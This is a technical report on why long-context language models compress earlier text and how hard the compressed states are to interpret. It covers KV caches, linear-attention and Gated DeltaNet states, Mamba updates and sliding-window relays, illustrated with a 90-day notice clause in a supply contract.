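# Interpretability of compressed states in efficient long-context language models

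## Why long inputs are compressed, and what it means to inspect the result

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Many current models accept very long texts, and some save memory by keeping a compressed summary of the earlier part instead of a full record. The summary consists of numbers inside the network. In interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent and what they do. This is difficult for compressed summaries because a person cannot read them to find out what the model kept from, say, page 12.

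Suppose a supply agreement runs to 60,000 tokens (the words and word-pieces into which a model splits its input). About a fifth of the way in, clause 14.3 lets the supplier raise prices only after 90 days' written notice, and no other clause refers to it. At the end of the document, a user asks whether a price rise on 1 May was valid, given a letter that arrived on 1 March. It was not, because the letter gave only 61 days' notice. To answer correctly, the model needs the 90-day figure from about 48,000 tokens earlier.

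### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a running sum, called the residual stream, of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of this sum as its input and adds its output back. After the last layer, a linear map turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

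The numbers in a residual stream can't be interpreted individually, partly because the stream's axes are arbitrary. Rotating the stream, and correspondingly rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the 512th entry has no meaning of its own. The stream also has relatively few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them communicate through it. They expected such "bottleneck activations" to be unusually hard to interpret. Summarizing a long input compresses the information further, because one set of numbers has to represent many positions.

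### Softmax attention and the KV cache

Much of a layer's work happens at each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the transformer, the layer computes three vectors from the stream at position *t*: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The key works roughly as a label, the value as the content behind the label, and the query as a search request. The output is a weighted average of values:

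$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. The product $q_t\cdot k_i$ is large when the query and the key point the same way. The softmax turns these products into positive weights that add up to one by taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum. Each layer runs several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel, each with its own projections.

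In the contract, a head processing the user's question can therefore form a query that matches the keys at clause 14.3, give those positions nearly all the weight, and copy their values directly to the end of the document. The 48,000 tokens in between don't lengthen this path, but they do add computation, because the total work in a softmax attention layer grows with the square of the input length.

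Later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones, because each position draws only on itself and the positions before it. Software therefore computes every key and value once and stores them. This store is the KV cache. Each new token adds its own entries and then reads the entire store. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size for an input of *s* tokens as

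$$B(s)=2\,L\,n_{kv}\,d_h\,s\,w$$

with *L* layers, $n_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer, $d_h$ numbers per head and *w* bytes per number; the 2 accounts for keys and values. Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at 2 bytes each. That comes to 327,680 bytes per token, 42 GB for an input of 128,000 tokens, and 328 GB for a million, more than the memory of four Nvidia H100 processors. Some architectures shrink the figure. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compact vector per layer in place of full keys and values and needs only 69,120 bytes per token, but its cache still grows in proportion to the input.

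Each request needs its own cache, so serving many users at once does not reduce the memory needed per user. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, *MosaicKV* (2026) puts the cache for eight simultaneous 128,000-token requests at 128 GB, eight times the size of the model's weights. Attention then takes up 84.7% of the time between output tokens, and 97.9% at a million tokens, a length that frontier models now accept.

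A token of text takes a few bytes to store, but its cache entry in Llama-3-70B takes 327,680 bytes. The cache holds intermediate results from the model's computation on the contract, with a separate set for each of the eighty layers. Compressing it can therefore save a lot of memory, but its contents can't be read as text.

### Explicit and implicit compression

Engineers have responded to this growth in two ways. Explicit token-level compression shortens the input by keeping, dropping or rewriting identifiable tokens. For example, a program might delete sentences that look irrelevant, or a second model might write an abstract. Implicit compression summarises the input in internal activations that don't correspond to particular tokens. The main example is the recurrent state of a linear-attention or state-space layer, a fixed-size array that the layer updates at each token. The appeal, as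 Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, is that such a layer needs only its current state to produce the next output and can discard the history. Local-global models also compress implicitly, because most of their layers attend only to a window of recent tokens and older content has to be carried forward in other vectors.

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" compression come from the literature, though usage varies. *From Context to EDUs* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses "implicit" more narrowly than this report does, to mean encoding a text into latent vectors that the model then takes as input. The paper prefers explicit methods, arguing that implicit ones tend to neglect the beginning and middle of a document, require special training, and cannot be used with commercial models that accept only text. It also concedes that deleting tokens or sentences makes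 a text less coherent and loses fine detail, so either kind of method could lose clause 14.3.

A related distinction appears in Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of how AI systems retain information. It defines latent memory as memory "carried implicitly in the model's internal representations", with the KV cache, activations, hidden states and latent embeddings as examples. Token-level memory, by contrast, consists of discrete units that are "externally accessible and inspectable". (The survey's remaining category is memory in the model's weights.)

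By this definition an ordinary KV cache is latent memory, even though it compresses nothing, because the survey sorts memories by whether they are stored as readable units or internal numbers. The distinction between explicit and implicit compression depends instead on whether each retained piece still corresponds to an identifiable token. In an ordinary cache it mostly does, since entry 12,031 came from token 12,031. Some methods save space by evicting entries from the cache. They leave a list of surviving positions, and anyone can print the words at those positions, so this report counts eviction as explicit compression, although Hu and colleagues classify it as latent memory. Methods that merge the entries of several tokens into new vectors destroy the correspondence, so their compression is implicit. Both kinds of method lose information permanently. The answer to a question about one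 clause in a long contract depends on an arbitrary earlier position, and Singh warns that eviction can make performance on such tasks drop suddenly.

Soft tokens fall in between. A soft token is a learned vector that represents a stretch of text and enters the model in place of an ordinary token. Hu and colleagues describe several versions, including Gist, which trains a model to produce a few "gist tokens" after it has processed a long prompt, and AutoCompressor, which encodes a long document into a small number of summary vectors. As with words, a person can count soft tokens, delete one, or see how much attention it receives. But soft tokens are not words, and they need not lie close to anything in the vocabulary.

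### Four questions for an inspector

"Interpretable" can mean several things when the object is a compressed memory. Four questions separate them, roughly in order of difficulty.

1. Decoding: can someone recover the content from the stored numbers? In the contract, does "90 days" come out?
2. Tracing: can someone say which source tokens the content came from?
3. Use: does the model's answer depend on that content?
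4. Editing: can someone change the content with a predictable result? Turning 90 into 30 inside the memory should flip the answer about the price rise to "valid" and leave the answers to other questions alone.

The evidence in the following sections answers some of these questions but not others, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one question for a result on the next.

Decoding can fail to recover information even when it is present. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. For any two prompts, the distance between these vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that power series describe it locally. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. The proof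 rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore give them identical vectors with probability zero, and the paper proves that training by gradient descent does not make the vectors identical. It also reports billions of comparisons across six models, none of which found two prompts with the same vector.

In principle, the last vector alone determines all 60,000 tokens of the contract, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient method for recovering them from that vector. Their recovery algorithm, SipIt, needs the vectors at every position. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the stored vector. The theorem also assumes smooth arithmetic, which rounding to low precision can violate, and it covers softmax transformers, so it does not establish whether the same is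 true of recurrent states.

Practical tests have been small so far. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and ten-token prompts, again with access to the vectors at all positions. Their search method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a larger search, at 15 to 28 seconds per token. SipIt recovered every prompt exactly at 0.65 seconds per token. Even at that speed, the contract would take about eleven hours, and probably longer, since each trial has to account for a longer prefix. Still, the results cast doubt on the claim in the survey by Hu and colleagues that the low readability of latent memory gives it intrinsic privacy protection, because someone who has the model can recover the whole text from vectors that mean nothing to a human reader.

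Tracing is easiest when the compressor is designed to support it. The method of Zhou and colleagues cuts a document into short units, records each unit's text, character offset and index number, and has a model output ranges of indices, such as 12–15, under generated headings. A program then fetches the original words. Entries in a KV cache also have indices, but an entry's position shows where the model computed the vector, not what the vector is about. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream at a token's position often has space reserved for information about other tokens. The entry at "notice" in clause 14.3 may therefore carry the number 90 from a few words earlier, or the definition of "Supplier" from page 1.

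Use is harder to establish than either, because a decoder can extract "90 days" from numbers that no later layer reads. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two transformer language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. Content outside the subspaces a layer reads has no effect on that layer, even if a decoder can easily find it. A correct answer doesn't prove use either, since the model may have learned from other contracts that 90 days is a common notice period. The direct test is to change the memory and run the model again. This can work without any decoding. If erasing a block of numbers makes the answer fail, something in the block mattered, though the test doesn't show what. The order of the four questions is therefore only rough. Editing comes last because it requires knowing where the content is and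 what else the same numbers encode.

### The contract in four kinds of memory

The contract takes up just under 20 GB in the KV cache of Llama-3-70B. If clause 14.3 is 40 tokens long, its entries take up 13 MB. An inspector can locate those entries exactly and use their position numbers to find the corresponding words in the saved text. The attention weights show which heads attended to the clause when the model produced its answer. Deleting the entries and running the model again tests whether the answer depended on them, although entries at later positions may already encode the number 90. The safe way to edit the clause is to change the contract and recompute the cache.

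A text summary might say that the supplier may raise prices on written notice but leave out the 90 days. A reader comparing it with the contract can see the omission and correct it. If the summary said 60 days, the figure would be just as easy to read, but the reader would need the original clause to catch the error, and a freely written summary doesn't point to that clause. Hu and colleagues say token-level memory suits legal and compliance work, among other areas, because such work needs verifiable provenance. A freely written summary meets only part of that need, and it doesn't show whether the model relied on a given sentence in it.

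Suppose instead that a compressor turns the contract into 32 soft tokens. The inspector can see that the model gave heavy weight to token 7 when it answered. If the compressor worked through the document in equal chunks, token 7 corresponds to a stretch of nearly 2,000 tokens that includes clause 14.3. If it processed the whole document at once, token 7 doesn't correspond to any particular passage. The inspector can easily remove the token, but changing 90 to 30 inside it would require knowing how the vector encodes a number of days, and the same vector also holds whatever else the chunk contained.

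In a recurrent model, each layer's state is an array that is the same size after 60,000 tokens as after 100. Every token of the contract has altered it, so it has no separate slots to count, no row that belongs to clause 14.3, and no stored attention weights to consult. An inspector who saved the state just before and just after the clause could subtract one from the other to see what the clause changed, but 48,000 further tokens have since altered the state. The number may also be gone. In 2022, Fu and colleagues tested how well models recalled which value went with a given key in a sequence of 20 symbols. Two-layer state-space models of the time scored 86% and 78%, while attention scored 100%. If an inspector searches a state for "90" and fails, the array doesn't show whether the model lost the number or the search used the wrong tool.

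## How linear attention summarises a text in a fixed-size matrix

Softmax attention needs the KV cache because it uses an exponential to compare each new query with every stored key separately. Linear attention uses a simpler comparison that lets the model add up information from past tokens before the query arrives. The sum, called the recurrent state, is a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text.

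### From a growing cache to a running sum

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, began by writing attention in a general form, with a similarity function in place of the exponential:

$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{i\le t}\mathrm{sim}(q_t,k_i)\,v_i}{\sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{sim}(q_t,k_j)}$$

Softmax attention is the case where $\mathrm{sim}(q,k)=\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt d)$. Other functions also work, provided they never go negative. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose functions that split into a product, $\mathrm{sim}(q,k)=\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns one list of numbers into another. The query is then a common factor in every term, so it can move outside the sums:

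$$o_t^\top=\frac{\phi(q_t)^\top\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top}{\phi(q_t)^\top\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)}$$

Neither remaining sum contains the query. The model can keep both as running totals and add one term to each per token:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)\,v_t^\top,\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)$$

The term $\phi(k_t)v_t^\top$ is an outer product, a table with one row per entry of $\phi(k_t)$ and one column per entry of $v_t$. Each cell holds the product of its row's entry and its column's entry. After adding this table to $S$, the layer does not use $k_t$ or $v_t$ again. In the supply contract, the layer adds clause 14.3 to $S$ about 48,000 tokens before the question about the price rise appears.

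No finite feature map reproduces the exponential exactly, because the exponential's power series contains every power of $q\cdot k$ and higher powers need more features. Katharopoulos and colleagues instead used a map that takes little compute and keeps the vectors the same length, replacing each positive entry $x$ with $x+1$ and each negative one with $e^x$. The resulting function differs from softmax attention and separates keys less sharply. If the scaled products of a query with two keys are 8 and 4, softmax gives the first key $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of the second, while a plain dot product gives it twice the weight. A query aimed at clause 14.3 therefore retrieves more of the other text along with it.

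Katharopoulos and colleagues came close to the quality of softmax attention in image generation and speech recognition, and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) note that plain linear attention trails transformers by a large margin on language. Most of the changes described below are attempts to close that gap.

Many later designs drop the denominator, partly because $z$ is a sum of positive numbers that only grows, which can make the model unstable. They also fold $\phi$ into the computation of keys and queries. This leaves two short equations, one for the write and one for the read:

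$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that, apart from normalisation, the equations of linear attention match those of a type of network from the early 1990s, in which one network sets the weights of another as the input arrives. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, contrast this with a conventional recurrent network, which carries a vector forward and keeps its weights fixed after training. In linear attention, the state is itself a matrix of weights computed from the text. The layer reads it by passing the query through a one-layer network with those weights.

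### What happens when keys overlap

Suppose keys have two entries and values are single numbers, so the state is a pair of numbers, starting at (0, 0). One token writes 5 at key (1, 0) and the next writes 3 at key (0, 1). The state is now (5, 3). The two keys are perpendicular, and reading with either one returns exactly the value written there.

A third token writes 10 at key (0.6, 0.8). This key also has length one, but it overlaps both of the others. The write adds 6 to the first entry and 8 to the second, so the state becomes (11, 11). Reading with the first key now gives 11 instead of 5, and reading with the second gives 11 instead of 3. Reading with the third key gives 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × 11 = 15.4, although the token wrote 10.

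The sequence of writes also can't be recovered from the state (11, 11). Two writes of 11, one at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), would have produced the same state. So would the original three writes in any other order, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. A plain linear-attention state records which of two clauses came first only if the keys or values encode position.

Schlag and colleagues state that stored associations avoid interfering with each other only if their keys are perpendicular, and a space with *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* such keys. When keys overlap, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triadic Linear Attention*, every other value interferes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. They consider the gradual degradation of an overfull state an advantage over a sliding window of recent tokens, which drops whole entries.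 Dropped entries are easier for an inspector to deal with, though, because in a recurrent state the record of clause 14.3 gets less accurate with each overlapping write, and there may be no particular token at which the model lost it.

### Gates

The first remedy is to let old content fade. Mamba-2, a state-space model, multiplies the state by a gate $\alpha_t$ before each write:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top$$

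The layer computes a gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. A gate near 1 preserves the state, while a gate near 0 clears it, which is useful when one document ends and an unrelated one begins. A read at token *t* scales the write from token *i* by the product of all the gates in between (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026, *Gated DeltaNet-2*). If each of the 48,000 gates after clause 14.3 equals 0.9999, the clause's write shrinks to 0.8% of its original strength. At 0.99999 it keeps 62%, and at 0.999 effectively nothing is left. A difference in the fourth or fifth decimal place of the gates can therefore determine whether the 90-day figure survives.

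A single gate shrinks everything in the matrix equally. Yang and colleagues object that a model has to weaken every association to forget one. Gating also does nothing about interference among old writes, because it only weakens old content relative to new content. For example, a gate of 0.5 turns (5, 3) into (2.5, 1.5), and the two entries keep the same ratio.

The gates in these layers depend on the current token's vector, and sometimes on those of a few earlier tokens, but not on the state. Irie and Gershman explain that this restriction allows training to process all positions in parallel, but prevents the layers from performing some computations that a fully recurrent network can. The gate at token 30,000 therefore doesn't depend directly on whether the state still contains an important number from clause 14.3. It may depend on this indirectly, because above the first layer the token's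 vector already carries context from the rest of the text.

### The delta rule and Gated DeltaNet

Schlag and colleagues proposed a more targeted remedy. Before writing, the layer reads the state with the new key to see what it already returns. It then subtracts that from the new value and writes only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$$

The gate $\beta_t$, again computed from the token, sets the strength of the correction. With keys of length one, $\beta_t=1$ replaces whatever the state returned for that key, and $\beta_t=0$ leaves the state unchanged.

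In the example, the state is (5, 3) when the third token arrives with the value 10. Its key already returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4, so with $\beta=1$ the delta rule adds only the missing 4.6. The state becomes (7.76, 6.68), and the third key now returns exactly 10. The error is left with the older associations, so the first two keys still return wrong values, although they are off by less than before.

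It also makes the state depend on token order. If the third token had come first, the later writes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have overwritten both entries, erasing the 10 and leaving the state at (5, 3).

Yang and colleagues, among others, also interpret the update as one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on the squared error between what the state returns for a key and the value it should return. In that sense, the state is a small model that the layer trains as it reads, with one step per token. In its survey of earlier results, *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) reports that the delta rule gives better memory capacity than plain addition for a state of the same size.

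Gated DeltaNet, the design of Yang and colleagues, combines the delta rule with a decay gate. The layer first fades the old state and then applies the delta rule to the faded version, $D_t$:

$$D_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1},\qquad S_t=D_t+\beta_t k_t\,(v_t-D_t^\top k_t)^\top$$

Together, the two steps multiply the old state by $\alpha(I-\beta kk^\top)$, where *I* is the identity matrix, and add the new write. The factor $\alpha$ fades the whole state, and the factor in brackets removes part of what lies along the current key. The table applies each rule to the third write in the example, with $\alpha=0.5$ wherever a rule has a decay gate. The first two keys return the two entries of the state. An ideal memory would return 5, 3 and 10.

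| Rule for the third write | State afterwards | Third key returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (11, 11) | 15.4 |
| Decay, then addition | (8.5, 9.5) | 12.7 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (7.76, 6.68) | 10 |
| Decay and delta rule, β = 1 | (6.88, 7.34) | 10 |

No rule could have returned all three values. Returning the first two requires the state to be (5, 3), and reading that state with the third key gives 5.4, which is not the third value.

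Yang and colleagues tested how the delta rule and the decay gate divide the work in trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. They hid a key and its value in filler text and asked for the value. When the filler was repetitive, and so gave the models little else to store, the delta rule alone found the value in 98.8% of cases at 8,000 tokens, against 30.4% for Mamba-2 and 91.8% for Gated DeltaNet. When the filler was real essays, the delta rule alone scored lowest at 4,000 tokens, with 18.6% against 56.2% for Mamba-2 and 92.2% for Gated DeltaNet. Yang and colleagues attribute Mamba-2's low score in the first test to its gates, which fade the value too quickly. They attribute the delta rule's low score in the second to the lack of a decay gate, without which the model can't clear out the essay text that piles up on top of the value. This explanation fits the arithmetic, but they inferred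 it from the scores and didn't measure what the states contained.

More recent variants use finer-grained gates. Kimi Delta Attention gives each entry of the key its own decay rate. Gated DeltaNet-2, from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, also replaces $\beta_t$ with two sets of gates, one controlling how much old content to erase and the other how much of the new value to write.

### Mamba's selective update

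State-space models arrived at nearly the same equations from control theory, where a state evolves in continuous time and a computer advances it in steps. In the basic version that Fu and colleagues start from, the matrices that update the state are fixed after training, so a comma and a price go through the same update. Mamba made the update selective by computing parts of it from the current token. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the Mamba-2 version as

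$$h_t=e^{\Delta_t A_t}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^\top h_t$$

This is a familiar update in different notation. $B_t$ corresponds to the key, $x_t$ to the value, $C_t$ to the query and $e^{\Delta_t A_t}$ to the decay gate. When $x_t$ is a single entry of the value, the state $h_t$ is a vector. Running the update for each entry and putting the vectors side by side gives the earlier state matrix.

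In Mamba-2, the step size $\Delta_t$ sets both the decay and the strength of the write. With $A=-1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the layer keeps 90% of the old state and writes the new token at a tenth of its strength. With $\Delta=2$, it keeps 14% and writes the token at double strength. The layer can therefore mostly ignore a token or mostly replace the old state with it, but a stronger write always comes with more forgetting. Gated DeltaNet computes its two gates separately.

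Mamba-3 makes the state harder to follow. It rotates each key by an angle that depends on all the tokens so far, so two tokens with the same original key can write in different directions, depending on the tokens between them. This rotation lets the model solve tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Mamba-3 also writes a mixture of the current token and the previous one. Like Mamba-2, it doesn't subtract what the state already returns for a key.

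### How much smaller the state is, and which models use it

In a typical layer, keys and values have 128 entries per head, so the state is a 128 by 128 matrix with 16,384 numbers. A KV cache for the same head stores 256 numbers per token, so it reaches that size after 64 tokens. By the end of the 60,000-token contract, the cache holds 15.4 million numbers per head, about 940 times as many as the state.

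The saving is smaller when a transformer's heads share keys and values, as they often do. In the 400-million-parameter models that Sieberling and colleagues trained, Gated DeltaNet's states take up 6.3 MB in total, while the transformer's cache grows by 12.6 MB per thousand tokens, which corresponds to one shared set of keys and values per layer. The cache is larger than the states after about 500 tokens, and for the contract it would still be more than a hundred times larger.

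Several current open models use such layers, usually in hybrids that keep some softmax attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives the proportions for two families. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer (48 and 16 in the 27-billion-parameter version). The two IBM Granite 4.0-H models in the study each have 36 Mamba-2 layers and four softmax layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron-H are also hybrids.

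In a hybrid model, part of the memory is as easy to locate as in an ordinary transformer. Qwen3.5-27B stores separate cache entries for clause 14.3 in 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 layers have only their recurrent states, and experiments are needed to determine how each kind of layer contributes to answering a question.

### Why the matrix is hard to read

The first obstacle is that the matrix stores only the sum of the tokens' outer products. Each outer product generally changes every cell, so after the model has read the contract, each of the 16,384 cells contains contributions from up to 60,000 tokens. An inspector can split the matrix back into outer products in infinitely many ways, and the matrix alone doesn't show which set the model actually added.

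Even a single write may combine information from several tokens. Gated DeltaNet passes keys and values through a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of its immediate neighbours. The value written at "notice" may therefore include some information from "90".

The state also has no content that an inspector could read without a query, because the direction of the query determines the mixture of writes that the state returns. The queries that matter come from questions the user hasn't asked yet, and they are vectors of 128 numbers rather than words. The result of each read is also a vector, and in Gated DeltaNet it goes through a normalisation step, another gate and a linear map before it reaches the residual stream.

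The key axis of the matrix is also as arbitrary as the axes of the residual stream. Applying the same rotation to every key and query in a head changes the numbers in the matrix but not the outputs read from it. This is true whether the matrix is updated by plain addition, with a single decay gate or by the delta rule. Giving each key entry its own decay rate, as Kimi Delta Attention does, breaks this symmetry. That makes the axes less arbitrary, but it doesn't show what each entry represents.

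Gates and corrections then change what earlier tokens wrote. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), which trains sparse autoencoders on these states, derives how a small change made to the state at one token evolves in Gated DeltaNet. If the later keys and gates stay the same, each subsequent step multiplies the change by $\alpha(I-\beta kk^\top)$, using numbers the model has computed anyway. The same algebra applies to an ordinary write, so someone who reruns the model on the contract and saves every key, value and gate can calculate exactly how much of clause 14.3's write remains in the final state. But the calculation needs a record about as large as the KV cache that the state was supposed to replace, and nobody can reconstruct that record from the final matrix.

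With the delta rule, even a full record doesn't settle how much credit each token should get. In the example, the third token added only 4.6 to reach its value of 10, because the first two had already contributed 5.4. We can credit the third token with 4.6, or we can say that it wrote 10 and erased 5.4 of what the others had written. Both accounts add up to the same state, but they divide the credit for its content differently.

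Finally, a model has many such matrices. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model that Zeng and colleagues studied, has 24 layers, 18 of which use Gated DeltaNet, and Young's experiments use 16 heads per layer in the same model. That makes 288 states, each with its own keys and gates, and 4.7 million numbers in total. Each layer works from a residual stream to which the layers below have already added their own reads, so the states are not independent summaries of the text. The 90 days might be in one of these matrices or spread across dozens, and a later layer might store a conclusion drawn from the clause without the number.

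## How local-global attention carries distant text forward

The window layers of a local-global model attend only to recent tokens. Any information they retain about a distant clause is in the vectors of other tokens, mixed with information about those tokens, rather than in a state matrix that researchers could search.

### Sliding windows and the relay

In a sliding-window layer with a window of *w* tokens, each token attends to itself and to the *w* − 1 tokens before it. The layer can discard older keys and values, so its cache stops growing at *w* entries.

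Suppose the window is 128 tokens and the number 90 in clause 14.3 is at position 12,000. In the first layer, position 12,127 is the last that can attend to it. If the token there attends to the number, the layer adds some information about it to that token's residual stream. In the second layer, the token at position 12,254 can't attend to position 12,000, but it can attend to 12,127 and pick up the information there. Each further layer can carry the information another 127 positions, so it can reach position 12,635 after five layers.

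Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, proves the general rule. (This is a different Yang from the one who led the work on Gated DeltaNet.) After *L* layers, a token's vector can depend on at most

$$L(w-1)+1$$

positions, counting its own. Five layers with a window of 128 therefore reach 636 positions.

Each hop moves the information up one layer, and nothing inside the network moves it back down. To carry the 90 across the 48,000 tokens to the user's question by this route, a model would need 378 layers with 128-token windows, or 24 layers with 2,048-token windows. The number can return to the first layer only if the model writes it in its output, because each generated token enters the network there.

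### What survives the relay

The formula gives the positions that could influence a token, but not how much influence they have. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the same distinction applies in image recognition. Influence on a unit follows a bell curve across the area of the image that could affect it, and is noticeable in only a fraction of that area.

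MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* makes a similar argument about language models and puts the effective reach at around one window, however many layers the model has. One reason is that attention dilutes information. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 128 positions gives each of them less than 1% of the weight, and the next layer averages the result again. The other reason is that each layer adds a modest amount to a residual stream vector that already describes its own token. Information from other tokens therefore makes up a small share of the vector, and that share shrinks each time the information passes to another token.

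*LT2* (2026) estimates how far influence spreads, assuming that attention is even across the window. Without a residual stream, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of layers, so four times as many layers would only double it. With a residual stream that supplies 90 to 99% of each layer's output, influence fades exponentially beyond two or three windows, and *LT2* concludes that further passes through the layers don't help. That conclusion looks too strong. If attention supplies 5% of each layer's output, information makes 1.6 hops on average in 32 layers and 3.2 in 64, so depth should help somewhat. The assumption of even attention matters more, because a trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token and so dilute that token's information very little.

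These calculations describe an idealised network, but DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested trained models in *Thinking Outside the Box*. They gave five models a rolling cache of 512 tokens, which dropped its oldest entry after each new token and kept the rest without recomputing them. The prompt contained a secret code, then filler about trees, roads and weather, and finally a request for the code. The models ranked four candidate answers, so guessing would score 25%. As a control, the same models read only the last 512 tokens from scratch.

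In a harder version, the prompt began with a statement that the code would follow a certain marker. Filler came next, then the marker and the code. In the hardest setting, at least 512 tokens of filler separated the statement from the code, and the code had also left the cache before the question. The table gives the accuracy with the rolling cache.

| Model | Code 2 tokens outside the last 512 | Code 10 tokens outside | Hardest setting |
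|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | near chance | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | near chance | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% | near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% | 39.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% | 62.9% |

In all three columns, the final token could no longer attend to the code, so later tokens must have carried it forward. The relay therefore works in some models, at least over short distances. Of the five models, only Mistral 7B and Meta's Muse Glimmer use sliding windows in their published designs. This suggests models learn to relay information when their architecture requires it, but the five also differ in size, training data and numerical precision, and DeLise and Cromelin don't claim to have isolated the cause.

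The distances are also short. The code was never more than about 770 tokens before the end, while clause 14.3 is about sixty times as far from the user's question. A model could also pass a four-way choice with only partial information about the code, but it needs the exact number to answer the question about the price rise.

Another of their results shows that the readable text left by cache eviction, an explicit compression method, can understate what information the model still has. When the code was the oldest token in the window but its introduction ("The secret code is defined by the following identifier:") had left it, average accuracy was 95.8% with the rolling cache and 40.2% with the control. The models had computed the code's cache entry while the introduction was still visible, and the entry retained the information that this was the secret code.

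### Attention sinks and global layers

Window attention's performance collapses when the window moves past the first few tokens of a text, even when no distant facts are needed. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that language models give these tokens far more attention than their meaning warrants. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to look up must still put its weight somewhere, and models learn to put it on these tokens, which are called attention sinks. Keeping the first four tokens visible alongside the most recent *w* − 4 prevents the collapse. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) also describes the view that sinks keep tokens distinct by stopping them from mixing too much as they pass through many layers.

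Sinks make attention maps harder to interpret, because the heaviest weight may fall on a token that contributes nothing to the answer. They also complicate the rolling-cache experiment, which dropped the first tokens along with the other old ones, so some of the decline in the Qwen and Llama models could come from losing the sinks. That loss can't explain the whole decline, since four of the five models still did well in the marker test while the code was in the cache and the announcement was less than a window away from the code.

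The usual remedy for limited reach is to let a few layers attend to everything. Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three layers with 2,048-token windows and one global layer. In the global layers, clause 14.3 keeps its own cache entries, and the user's question can attend to them directly. Only those layers have a cache that grows with the contract. (DeLise and Cromelin cut the cache of Glimmer's global layers to 512 tokens as well, so their results describe the relay rather than the model's normal behaviour.)

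After one global layer, a token's vector can depend on the entire earlier text, so it is unclear what the relay still contributes. Yang compared two local patterns in models with 205 million parameters: an ordinary sliding window of 128 tokens and the Post-Boundary Bridge, which cuts the text into blocks of 128 tokens. In the bridge, each token attends to the earlier part of its own block, and tokens in the first half of a block also attend to the last 64 tokens of the previous block. The bridge passes information forward more slowly than the sliding window, at 64 positions per layer.

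When all 20 layers were local, the sliding window predicted ordinary text better than the bridge and more often found the right source token among four candidates (54.3% against 46.8%). When every fourth layer was global, the two predicted text equally well, but the bridge did better on retrieval, with 81.3% against 76.5% for the window. A model with only global layers scored 69.8%. The long relay seems to help little once global layers are available, though local layers still have to exchange information between neighbours. Without any link between blocks, a feature computed just before a block boundary could take up to four layers to reach the token after it.

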